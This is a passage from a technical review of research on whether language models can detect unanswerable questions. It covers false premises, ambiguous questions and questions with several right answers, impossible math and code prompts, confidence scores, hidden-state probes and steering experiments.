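Anthropic's models do much better on this benchmark. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. Arena, a site that compares models, reports that extended reasoning made most other companies' models worse at detecting nonsense. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning helped modestly, but a model could check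 most of the false claims they tested against facts it had learned, and nonsense may give it nothing to check. Arena concludes that the ability comes from particular training choices and not from size or reasoning alone.

These benchmark scores come only from nonsense questions, so a model could score highly partly by disputing more questions of every kind. That would have a downside, since Wang and colleagues report that weak checking of premises makes models worse at answering questions in general.

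Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 groups recognizing false premises with avoiding factual errors, and describes both as "knowledge-calibration". On that view, a model that can detect the limits of its knowledge would also detect false premises. The *CREPE* results suggest that, at least among small models, a model can have one ability without the other. Anthropic might be right about its own much larger models, but its rejection rates can't show this, because they measure a model's responses, not whether both abilities rely on the same internal signal.

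No published study appears to have scored a trained correctness predictor on a frontier model's answers to false-premise questions. The nearest attempt, by Pandey and colleagues, used Apple's much smaller on-device model. They trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones among 3,019 confident answers, using 15 features that a user could see, such as length and hedging. Its AUROC was only 0.55. Of the 2,161 wrong answers, 108 were made-up answers to false-premise questions, and the paper gives no separate figure for them. These answers were also in the training data, labelled as wrong, so the result wouldn't show how well a predictor trained only on answerable questions catches them.

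Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of most commercial models, but they may be able to use another model's instead. Ashuach and colleagues found that one model's hidden states predict another model's correctness about as well as that model's own hidden states do. A researcher could therefore grade a commercial model's answers to ordinary questions, train a predictor on the hidden states of an open-weight model reading the same questions, and then apply the predictor to *CREPE*.

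## Ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers

An ambiguous question may contain nothing false or unfamiliar, and a model may know the answer to every reading of it. Other questions have several right answers, such as a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. A model's answers to both kinds of question can vary between attempts, and many confidence scores treat this variation as a sign of ignorance. A useful score would be high for the desert question and low for the ambiguous one, unless the model was about to ask what the person meant.

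### Matched triplets

*Why Don't You Know?* compares these cases using 539 triplets of questions on matched topics. The researchers took questions with a list of right answers from *MAQA* (2024), an earlier collection. GPT-5 rewrote each question twice, once so that only one answer was right and once so that any item on the list would be right. It then removed a key detail from the single-answer version, so that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. Annotators checked every question. GPT-5 was worst at writing the ambiguous versions, and the annotators edited 218 of those 592 questions and discarded 26.

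In an example from the instructions to GPT-5, the single-answer question asks which Indo-Aryan language, spoken mainly in the Jammu region, India added to its list of recognised languages in 2003 (Dogri). The ambiguous version is "Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India?", and a good reply asks which region. A question with several right answers, such as "Name one of India's officially recognised languages", could complete the triplet.

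The researchers tested 16 scores on five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. None of the scores is a trained correctness predictor, because none learns from graded answers. For one score, semantic entropy, they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the model spread its probability over the groups. For another, verbalized confidence, they showed the model its own answer and asked for the probability that the answer was right.

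The study's main metric is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Suppose a model answers 7 of 10 questions correctly, and a system withholds its answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain. If the score is no better than chance, about 70% of the remaining answers will be right however many the system withholds. An ideal score would remove the three wrong answers first, leaving only right ones. Plotting the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share withheld gives a curve, and

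PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random),

where A is the area under each curve up to the point where the system has withheld 75% of the answers. An ideal score has a PRR of 1, random withholding has a PRR of 0, and a negative value is worse than random. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.589 | 0.611 |
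| Several right answers | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| One right answer, with ambiguous questions mixed in | 0.444 | 0.422 |
| All three kinds together | 0.425 | 0.319 |

Only a request for clarification counts as right on the ambiguous questions. Both scores do best when each question has one right answer, the case most evaluations of confidence scores cover.

### Right answers that look uncertain

For scores based on probabilities, the drop on questions with several right answers has a simple explanation. Suppose a question x has N right answers and the model knows them all, giving each a probability of 1/N. The simplest measure of uncertainty for an answer y is

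−log p(y | x) = −log(1/N) = log N,

and the entropy of the model's answers has the same value. India officially recognises 22 languages in this list, so a model that was equally likely to name any of them would have an uncertainty of log 22 ≈ 3.1, although it couldn't go wrong. A model that splits its probability evenly between the right answer and a wrong one has an uncertainty of only log 2 ≈ 0.7, although it will be wrong half the time. The score ranks these two cases the wrong way round.

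The error should be larger in models that know more of the right answers, and the results fit this. When questions had several right answers, the PRR of semantic entropy rose slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.611 to 0.640, but fell for Llama-3.3-70B, from 0.743 to 0.237. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that the smaller models may know only one valid answer and keep giving it.

The log N argument doesn't explain why verbalized confidence did so badly. Its PRR for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.764 to 0.076, even though the model was judging a single answer, whose correctness doesn't depend on the alternatives. Perhaps the model states a lower probability when other good answers exist, but the study doesn't test this.

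A trained correctness predictor can avoid mistaking a spread of right answers for ignorance, because its training labels can count any right answer as a success. In the composite-number example from Kadavath and colleagues, a model that guesses at random would have a P(IK) of 0.74, since 74 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are composite. The entropy of its answers would be log 100 ≈ 4.6, which looks like complete ignorance. The 0.74 is an accurate forecast of whether the next answer will be right, but it would be misleading to take it to mean that the model knows what a composite number is.

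This advantage depends on the training questions. If each has only one right answer, low output confidence nearly always coincides with an error, and a predictor that relies on that confidence may give low scores to good answers when a question has several.

### Ambiguous questions that look settled

Ambiguous questions tend to cause the opposite error. A model can pick one reading and answer it consistently, which makes its confidence look justified. In the triplet study, Llama-3.1-8B asked for clarification on 19 of the 539 ambiguous questions, Qwen2.5-14B asked on 4, and the other three models never asked. The prompt probably contributed to these low counts, since it told the models to reply in one sentence and provide only the answer.

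We can use the study's AUROCs to compare ambiguous questions with those the models got wrong. For a model that never asked for clarification, every reply to an ambiguous question counts as an error. The AUROC for the mixed set is then a weighted average of two figures, one comparing correct items with wrong items and one comparing correct items with ambiguous questions. Gemma-3-12B, for example, got 167 single-answer questions wrong. Its semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.804 on the single-answer questions and 0.734 on the mixed set, so the unknown figure x satisfies

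0.734 = (167 × 0.804 + 539 × x) / 706,

which gives x ≈ 0.71. The table shows the results for the three models that never asked for clarification.

| Model | Semantic entropy: correct vs wrong | Semantic entropy: correct vs ambiguous | Verbalized confidence: correct vs wrong | Verbalized confidence: correct vs ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
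| GPT-4.1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

Both scores are worse at separating ambiguous questions from correct items than at separating wrong items from correct ones, although the difference is small in two cases. The GPT-4.1 figures for wrong items are imprecise because that model got only 28 single-answer questions wrong. A developer who chose a threshold using single-answer questions would probably approve a larger share of the ambiguous questions than of the wrong items.

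Ambiguity still affects the scores. Correct items outrank ambiguous ones by semantic entropy 71% of the time for both Gemma and GPT-4.1. If removing the key detail had no effect, each ambiguous question would score the same as the single-answer question it came from, and the rates would be only 59% for Gemma and 51% for GPT-4.1. Some of this difference may come from the odd wording of the ambiguous questions, which often mention "that region" or "that building" without identifying it.

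*MAQA* also found that questions with several right answers reduced the AUROC of confidence scores much more than ambiguous questions did. Most ambiguous questions ask for a single answer, and models tend to give one.

*Why Don't You Know?* repeats part of the test on two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Their token probabilities aren't available, so this test covers only verbalized confidence and four measures of how much repeated answers differ. For GPT-5.4, the PRR of verbalized confidence fell from 0.625 to 0.475 on questions with several right answers and to 0.577 with ambiguous questions mixed in. For GPT-5.6, it fell from 0.478 to 0.209 and 0.387, respectively. Counting the distinct answers GPT-5.6 gave was slightly worse than random on questions with several right answers. Greater capability hasn't removed the problem for untrained scores, but the test included no trained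 predictor.

Whether a model's answers vary also depends on how many readings of the question it knows about. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the 2016 film will say Johansson every time. Its answers look the same as answers to an unambiguous question, so no measure of how much they vary can reveal the other reading. The researchers call the readings that exist "world ambiguity" and those the model can answer "model ambiguity". In the researchers' tests, larger models could answer more of the readings, but even the strongest fell well short of answering them all.

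### What the output can't reveal

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that part of the problem can't be fixed by choosing a better formula. They study questions that still have several right answers when fully specified, so clarification wouldn't help. Write p* for the true distribution of right answers and p for the distribution of the model's answers. The mismatch between the model's answers and the truth, measured as cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

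CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The first part, H(p*), is the entropy that comes from having several right answers. In this framework, a confidence score should estimate the second part, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

If only one answer is right, H(p*) is zero and the second part becomes −log p(y*), where y* is the right answer. High entropy in the model's answers then means no answer, including the right one, has much probability, so the model's error must be large. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small error, since the model could give a wrong answer high probability, but this can't happen too often in a model that is accurate on average. This explains why entropy works well on ordinary trivia.

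The connection no longer holds when a question can have several right answers. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of one half each. If both are right and equally common, its error is zero. If only one is right, its error is log 2. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no function of it can distinguish them. The general proof uses the same idea for any distribution p over K answers. If the true distribution is also p, the error is zero. If the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely, the model gives it a probability of at most 1/K, so the error is at least log K.

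The result covers any score, trained or not, that is computed only from the distribution of answers. It doesn't cover probes, because a hidden state could also show what kind of question the model is processing. Tomov and colleagues therefore tested probes on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They trained linear probes and small neural networks to predict the error from the hidden state at the last token of the question. To estimate p*, they counted how often Wikipedia stated each right answer. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

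The table shows how often each score ranked a question with a larger error above one with a smaller error. Chance is 0.5, and the ranges cover the six models.

| Score | Trivia with one right answer | 468 questions based on MAQA | 2,553 questions based on AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

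The probes lost most of their advantage over chance, just as semantic entropy did. But these probes had a more demanding target than a correctness predictor does. A model that always names Elsa is always right, and a correctness predictor should give it a high score. In this test, the model's error would be infinite because it gives Anna no probability. The result is good evidence that hidden-state probes are poor at estimating how closely a model matches the frequencies in its training text. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can tell a right answer from a wrong one when a question has several right answers.

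### Adding an ambiguity signal

If confidence means something different on ambiguous questions, telling a predictor which questions are ambiguous might help it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained small neural networks to predict errors from six measures of uncertainty. They then trained a separate classifier to detect ambiguity and used its output â, the probability that a question is ambiguous, to blend two error predictors:

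ĉ = (1 − â) E_u(x) + â E_a(x).

Here x holds the uncertainty measures, and E_u and E_a are networks for unambiguous and ambiguous questions. A comparison version replaces â with the dataset's labels, 0 or 1. The table shows the PRR for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, a collection of questions from web searches in which annotators marked the ambiguous ones, and on TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. "Iterative prompting" measures how much the model's answers change when earlier answers are added to the prompt.

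| Test set and input | No ambiguity signal | Dataset labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

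The ambiguity signal helps, but perhaps not mainly because it measures ambiguity. On TriviaQA, the dataset's ambiguity labels did not improve the predictor that used iterative prompting, while the predicted ambiguity score nearly tripled its PRR. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a continuous probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. It seems at least as likely that the predicted score contains other information about which questions the model gets wrong. When the predictor already had all six measures, the dataset labels raised its PRR by only 0.020 on AmbigQA and by almost nothing on TriviaQA.

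The TriviaQA labels also came from a language model and may be unreliable. The paper reports that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, but its accuracies for ambiguous and unambiguous questions imply that nearly half of the test questions were labeled ambiguous.

How the study grades answers matters even more for the approval rate. Staliūnaitė and colleagues count an answer to an ambiguous question as right if it fits any accepted reading. One of their examples asks how many levels there are in Pac-Man, and the accepted answers are 256 (the total) and 21 (the point after which the game stops getting harder). A predictor that used semantic entropy alone put the chance of an error at 73.8%, and adding the ambiguity signal lowered it to 0.0%. That is an improvement under this grading, but the triplet study counts a direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, so the same change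 there would turn a rejection into a wrongful approval. A developer who wants the model to ask for clarification would therefore need to use the signal in the opposite way, to raise the predicted chance of an error.

The study also measured how well individual features detect ambiguity. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, the six uncertainty measures had AUROCs of 0.54 or 0.55, while classifiers trained on hidden states reached 0.71 and 0.73. This is close to Wagner's result for false premises. On TriviaQA, which has automatic labels, hidden states were no better than the uncertainty measures.

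These error predictors had ambiguous questions in their training data. No published study appears to have trained a correctness predictor only on unambiguous questions and then tested it on ambiguous ones. An experimenter could use the triplets to do this, by training a predictor on the single-answer versions and applying it to the ambiguous versions of held-out questions.

But a developer may not have a training set free of ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that more than half of the search questions examined for AmbigQA were underspecified. Many predictors learn from questions like these, with labels based on the answer the dataset lists. The usual training data therefore includes ambiguous questions, but labels them as ordinary successes and failures. A predictor trained this way could learn to approve an ambiguous question whenever the model is likely to choose the most common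 reading.

### Detecting ambiguity without asking

Models often show signs of recognising ambiguity but don't act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* asked ten models to label questions as ambiguous or unambiguous, and separately asked them to answer the same questions. Most of the models labelled 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. When answering, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Most of the models predate 2025, including GPT-4.1's predecessors and Claude 3.5.

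The gap is real, but the models' accuracy on ambiguous questions overstates how well they detected ambiguity. Most of them did noticeably worse on unambiguous questions, which they often called ambiguous too. A model that called every question ambiguous would get all the ambiguous ones right. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, with about 90% accuracy on unambiguous questions and 15 to 27% on ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more likely to call a question unambiguous and less likely to ask for clarification, although the passages couldn't show what the person asking had meant. The paper's explanation, which it doesn't test, is that training rewards direct answers.

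Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, looked for ambiguity in models' hidden states. They had a language model make clear medical questions vague, for example by leaving out clinical details. They then trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state in four open-weight models to distinguish the clear questions from the vague ones. The probes' average AUROC was 49% higher than that of the uncertainty measures used for comparison. Asking for clarification when the probe detected ambiguity raised the models' accuracy by an average of 9.48%.

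The vague questions lack details that the clear ones contain, so a probe could separate them partly by specificity or length. A detector trained on the triplets might also learn to rely on phrases like "that region". Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise a similar objection to comparing ambiguous questions with clarified rewrites, since rewriting introduces systematic differences in wording. Their classifiers' AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA is probably a better guide to how well ambiguity in ordinary questions can be detected from hidden states, because that test compares different questions as people asked them.

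Recognising ambiguity also helps little if the model can't use the reply to its clarifying question. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, tested models when they could ask questions and when they could only search for information. GPT-5's score rose from 6.4 to 20.2 when it could ask, but GPT-4o's fell from 12.1 to 4.6. Linear probes could partly identify the type of ambiguity from the hidden states of open-weight Qwen models, yet two of those models also did worse when they could ask.

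### Estimating ambiguity from clarifications

A system can also look for ambiguity by listing possible readings of a question. Earlier methods had the model answer each reading and measured how much the answers differed. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that these answers can mislead. A model that knows little about the topic may give the same guess for every reading, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different answers to two wordings of the same reading, which makes an unambiguous question look ambiguous.

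Their method scores ambiguity without using answers. A language model writes clarified versions of the question, and the system groups versions with the same meaning and uses the entropy of the groups as the ambiguity score. Across three benchmarks covering text questions, questions about images and database queries, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that used answers, and needed 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The improvement in detection is small, and 0.63 is still far from reliable.

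The method can also flag questions that don't need clarification. For example, "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to height to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but the answer may be the same either way. If so, the question isn't ambiguous in the sense used here, and a correctness predictor should accept it.

Tang and colleagues ask the model for all plausible answers, have it write a clarified question for each, and then have it answer those questions several times. They keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. If Holloway passes this check for the 1967 film and Johansson for the 2016 one, the model can answer both readings of the question, so it makes sense for it to ask which film the person meant. In seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, this method recovered the set of answers better than any other the group tried.

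The check can find only readings that the model can already answer. If the model can answer only for the 2016 film, the method returns a single answer, Johansson, and the question still looks unambiguous.

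## Impossible mathematics and code questions

Rewriting a clear question to make it ambiguous also changes its wording, and a probe can respond to the wording instead of the ambiguity. Questions in mathematics and code can be matched much more closely. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, while cot(−495°) is 1. In Python, `("1").startswith("1")` returns True, but removing the first pair of quotation marks gives `(1).startswith("1")`, which raises an error. The possible and impossible versions share a topic and nearly every character, and formal rules determine which one has an answer, so no human judgment is needed to label them.

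### Building the pairs

Du and Hu had a language model generate 800 pairs of math questions in 16 categories and 800 pairs of code questions in 8 categories. The possible and impossible questions in each pair involve the same operation and follow similar templates. Programs removed duplicates and checked that the possible code expressions returned a value and that the impossible ones raised the right error or never finished. Prompt length did not distinguish possible from impossible questions (AUROC 0.498).

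Du's earlier paper, *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026), was less strict about which questions it counted as unanswerable. It paired `max([3, 1, 4, 1, 5])` with `max([])`, which fails because an empty list has no largest element. But it also counted 17 times the current number of moons of Jupiter as unanswerable, although astronomers can supply the number of moons. The newer collection leaves out such real-world quantities.

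### How the probe works

For each model and dataset, Du and Hu recorded the hidden state h from one fixed layer at the last token of every prompt. They fitted the probe on half the prompts and tested it on the other half.

They began by finding the 100 directions along which the hidden states of the possible prompts varied most. These directions probably reflect topic, phrasing and format, so the researchers subtracted them from every hidden state:

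R(h) = h − VVᵀh,

where the columns of V are the 100 directions. They then averaged what remained for the impossible prompts (μ_U) and the possible ones (μ_A), and took the direction from one average to the other:

d = (μ_U − μ_A) / |μ_U − μ_A|.

A new prompt's score is the cosine of the angle between its remainder and d:

score(h) = R(h) · d / |R(h)|.

Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, AUROC averaged 0.939 and ranged from 0.841 to 0.993. The 11 models had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The subtraction helped only modestly, since the difference of means on complete hidden states averaged 0.907. The signal also doesn't depend on instruction training, since the probe averaged 0.98 on the math pairs in six models without it.

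A correctness predictor would not necessarily pick up this signal. Du and Hu tried four methods of finding the direction without labels, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.675. Semantic entropy, which is computed from a model's outputs, scored 0.625 on 100 math prompts for a Llama model, compared with 0.841 for a probe on the model's hidden states.

Some of the probe's success may come from telltale symbols. An impossible division has a zero after the division sign, and a greatest-common-divisor question with no answer contains an irrational number such as π. In a breakdown covering eight models, the probe scored 1.000 on the divisor questions for every model. It scored between 0.55 and 0.96 on inverses of singular matrices, where the impossibility depends on a relationship between the entries. The cotangent and `startswith` examples belong to two of the harder categories, undefined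 trigonometry (0.67 to 0.87) and attribute errors (0.63 to 0.89). Du and Hu's controls don't include a text-only classifier like the one Wagner used on SelfAware, so we can't tell how close such a classifier would come to 0.939.

### Is "impossible" the same as "hard"?

The probe might detect difficulty instead of impossibility. Under the shared-signal hypothesis, hard questions with answers would also score high on Du and Hu's direction. Du and Hu tested this by using the direction to separate hard from easy answerable questions. The AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.96 for separating impossible from possible questions.

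If the scores in each group were normally distributed with the same spread, these figures would put the mean scores of hard and easy questions 0.4 standard deviations apart, and those of impossible and possible questions 2.5 apart. Similarly, Wagner's detector, which was trained without wrong items, also picked up a little of the difference between right and wrong answers.

The control is good evidence that the direction doesn't mainly track difficulty, at least as Du and Hu measured it. But their appendix describes the test in two sentences and doesn't define "hard", name the models or give the number of questions. A licence note mentions a "difficulty-controlled" set derived from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

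The missing definition matters because a hard question isn't necessarily one that the model gets wrong. Suppose the shared-signal hypothesis were entirely true, so that the direction separated wrong items from correct ones as well as it separates impossible questions from possible ones, with an AUROC of 0.96. Let p_hard and p_easy be the shares of hard and easy questions that the model gets wrong, and suppose difficulty affects the score only through those errors. The AUROC for hard against easy questions would be

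0.5 + (p_hard − p_easy) × (0.96 − 0.5).

If the model missed 30% of the hard questions and 6% of the easy ones, this would come to 0.61, the published figure. The control therefore can't rule out a shared signal for questions the models get wrong and questions that are impossible, unless we know how often the models failed on the hard questions.

How well probes can predict difficulty also depends on how difficulty is defined. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict difficulty ratings. The best rank correlation was 0.88 for competition problems rated by human success, but 0.58 for GSM8K problems rated by the success of language models. If both the ratings and the predictions were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.58 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78 for separating the harder half of the problems from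 the easier half. So if Du and Hu used ratings similar to the GSM8K ones, even a probe trained to detect difficulty would have scored well below 0.96.

Lugoloobi and colleagues later found that a model's success rate becomes less closely related to how difficult humans find the questions as the model reasons for longer. A control based on human ratings could therefore miss questions that are hard for the model being tested.

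A direction can also track correctness and still do badly on grade-school math, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found with directions trained on trivia. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports that difficulty can be read at every layer but takes many directions to capture. A low score along one direction does not show whether the rest of the hidden state represents hard and impossible questions similarly.

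Finally, Du and Hu calculate AUROC so that it comes out the same if all the scores are reversed. If they did so here too, an AUROC of 0.61 could mean that easy questions, not hard ones, scored slightly closer to the impossible ones.

A better test would compare three groups of questions built from one template, such as divisions the model gets right, divisions with long numbers that it gets wrong, and divisions by zero. An experimenter could also train a correctness predictor on only the first two groups and see how it scores the third, which Du and Hu didn't test. Benchmarks rarely distinguish the second group from the third. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that *AbstentionBench* has only answerable and unanswerable classes, with no separate class for answerable problems the model can't solve.

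### Recognition without refusal

Even if models represent impossibility before they answer, they often don't object. In the labelled replies of four models, they acknowledged the problem for 184 of 386 impossible prompts, about 48%, and answered the rest as if nothing were wrong.

Earlier work traced refusals of harmful requests to a single direction in the hidden states. Du and Hu estimated this direction for each model from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and compared it with the impossibility direction. The mean cosine was 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Their explanation is that the model has the information it needs, but its trained refusal mechanism doesn't use it.

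The separation is less complete than that figure suggests. Before the 100 main directions were subtracted, the mean cosine was 0.24, and it reached 0.78 for Gemma-3-4B on code. Du and Hu attribute most of this overlap to topic and format, but the model works with the full hidden state. The safety-refusal direction also separated possible from impossible math questions fairly well (average AUROC 0.83).

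A low cosine is also unsurprising, since a good reply to cot(−540°) is "undefined" rather than a refusal to help. Du and Hu therefore built another direction from the difference between impossible prompts where the model acknowledged the problem and those it simply answered. Its mean cosine with the impossibility direction was 0.40 across the six combinations in the main comparison. Each estimate used only about 50 prompts, so sampling noise may have lowered the figure.

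A positive cosine here means that the prompts the model acknowledged as impossible lay further along the impossibility direction, on average, than the ones it answered. The model may therefore have answered some questions because it did not recognize that they were impossible, especially in categories such as undefined trigonometry, where the probe itself is less reliable.

### Steering along the impossibility direction

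To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Du and Hu added it to the hidden states while the model answered possible questions, and subtracted it on impossible questions where the model had acknowledged the problem. They measured how often the reply changed from acknowledging a problem to giving an answer, or the reverse. The net effect is this rate minus the rate for a random direction of the same length. They tried four steering strengths, and the table gives the largest net effect in percentage points.

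| Model | Math, added | Math, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Only Mistral-7B responded strongly in all four tests. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B responded strongly on code, but on math the effects were weaker or mostly one-sided. Strong pushes often reduced the other models' replies to repetition or gibberish before the pushes could change the verdict. Some samples are also small. Gemma's 40 points on code are a net change in 6 of 15 replies.

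The labels add some uncertainty because a language model, aided by fixed rules, classified the replies, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases. A second check overturned 10 of 37 apparent changes for Mistral-7B on code, though the largest effect in that test stayed at 35 points. The Qwen3-8B labels had no such corrections. An earlier set of rules had put Mistral-7B's 44-point effect at 71 points because it missed replies that named the error Python would raise. It counted only 14 acknowledged problems before steering, instead of the current 27.

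These tests show that the direction can influence whether a model treats a question as valid. The benefit was smaller for what a developer would want, which is to stop the model from answering impossible questions. In a rougher, automated test of 16 models, steering reduced the rate of made-up answers to these questions by an average of 13 percentage points on math and 9 on code.

### False premises and missing passages

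The direction also partly works on questions that break no formal rule. Du and Hu applied the math direction, without retraining it, to FalseQA, the false-premise collection from *Won't Get Fooled Again*. The AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across eight models, so the direction was barely useful for some of them. They didn't test steering on these questions.

One test of the direction used pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage, where the passage answers only one of the two. Adding the direction to answerable questions had a net effect of 4 to 24 points. The opposite test was impossible to interpret, because without steering the four models acknowledged a missing answer in only 0, 1, 2 and 4 cases. In the 16-model test, steering reduced made-up answers to these questions by an average of 0.4 points.

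### Reasoning models

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that write out their reasoning recognize unsolvable problems even when they don't abstain. They gave five such models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, math problems with missing or unrealistic conditions. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but the models did so for only 17 to 54% of these problems. Yet by the end of the reasoning, probes on the hidden states distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with mostly above 80% accuracy. By then the model may already have written that something was missing, so this is weaker evidence of early recognition than the result from Du and Hu's probe, which reads only the prompt.

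Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a language model to judge whether a model's reasoning identified the information missing from a problem. After ordinary reinforcement learning on such problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases and declined to answer in 63.6%. If it declined only when it had identified the missing information, it failed to identify it in 22.2% of cases and identified it but answered anyway in 14.2%, so failed detection would account for more of the remaining errors. The researchers then trained the model to state whether a problem was answerable before trying to solve it, after which nearly every detection led to a refusal.

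The strongest commercial models have quickly become better at handling impossible questions. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2025 and early 2026 on 99 flawed research-level problems, and no model identified the flaw more than half the time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models to prove mathematical claims that recent papers had refuted. In 168 responses on the August 2026 version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved one. No open-weight model scored higher than a system that always declines would.

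GPT-6 Astra identified the claim as false in 77 of those responses and said it couldn't prove the claim in the other 91. The second reply avoids a wrong answer, but a model could also give it when a claim is true and the proof is too hard, so a refusal alone doesn't show whether the model recognized that no proof exists or only failed to find one.

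## Whether different kinds of unanswerable question share a signal

A developer can train an answerability detector only on the kinds of unanswerable question they have collected, and people will ask other kinds. The detector will catch those only if they produce a similar pattern in the model's hidden states. Researchers usually test this by training a probe on one kind of question and applying it, without retraining, to another. Wagner's SelfAware detector gives some reason for optimism, since it ranked sound questions above false-premise ones from *CREPE* 65 to 70% of the time.

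### Passages that lack the answer

The first experiments of this sort used questions about a passage of text. In one example from the SQuAD 2.0 collection, the passage states that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question asks what came after Early Gothic. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave such questions to three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. They also used Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They made questions from these two sets unanswerable by supplying similar paragraphs that lacked the answer.

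The models usually answered the unanswerable questions. Detecting these questions from the models' replies gave F1 scores of only 6 to 46 out of 100. Linear probes scored 76 to 90 on the same prompts. They were trained on 800 examples per dataset, using last-layer activations at the first token of the reply.

Probes trained on one dataset did worse on the others, but they still scored well above the F1 of 15 to 48 that probes got on the input layer, where the model hasn't yet combined the words. The input-layer probes are a weak baseline, though, because F1 depends on the mix of questions, and calling every question unanswerable would have scored 67 on SQuAD, 82 on Natural Questions and 57 on MuSiQue.

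Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether one model, Flan-UL2, used the signal. They altered its hidden states on SQuAD just enough that no linear classifier could recover answerability from them. The F1 of the model's own replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, but only from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the change mainly affected how the model handled unanswerable questions.

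### One direction for four datasets

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) found better transfer with a simpler detector. They used Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B and added a fourth dataset, RepLiQA, whose passages aren't on the web, so the models can't answer from memory. For each layer and each of the last few token positions before the reply, they computed the direction from the mean activation on answerable questions to the mean activation on unanswerable ones.

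The researchers prompted the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer. They added each candidate direction to the hidden state and measured how much more likely the model became to start writing that word. They kept the direction with the strongest effect and scored each new question by how far its hidden state lay along that direction.

The table shows Llama's F1, averaged over the answerable and unanswerable classes. Each row is a direction from one dataset, and each column is a test set. The researchers set each test set's threshold using other labelled questions from that set.

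| Source of the direction | SQuAD | RepLiQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.7 | 91.5 | 77.4 | 77.0 |
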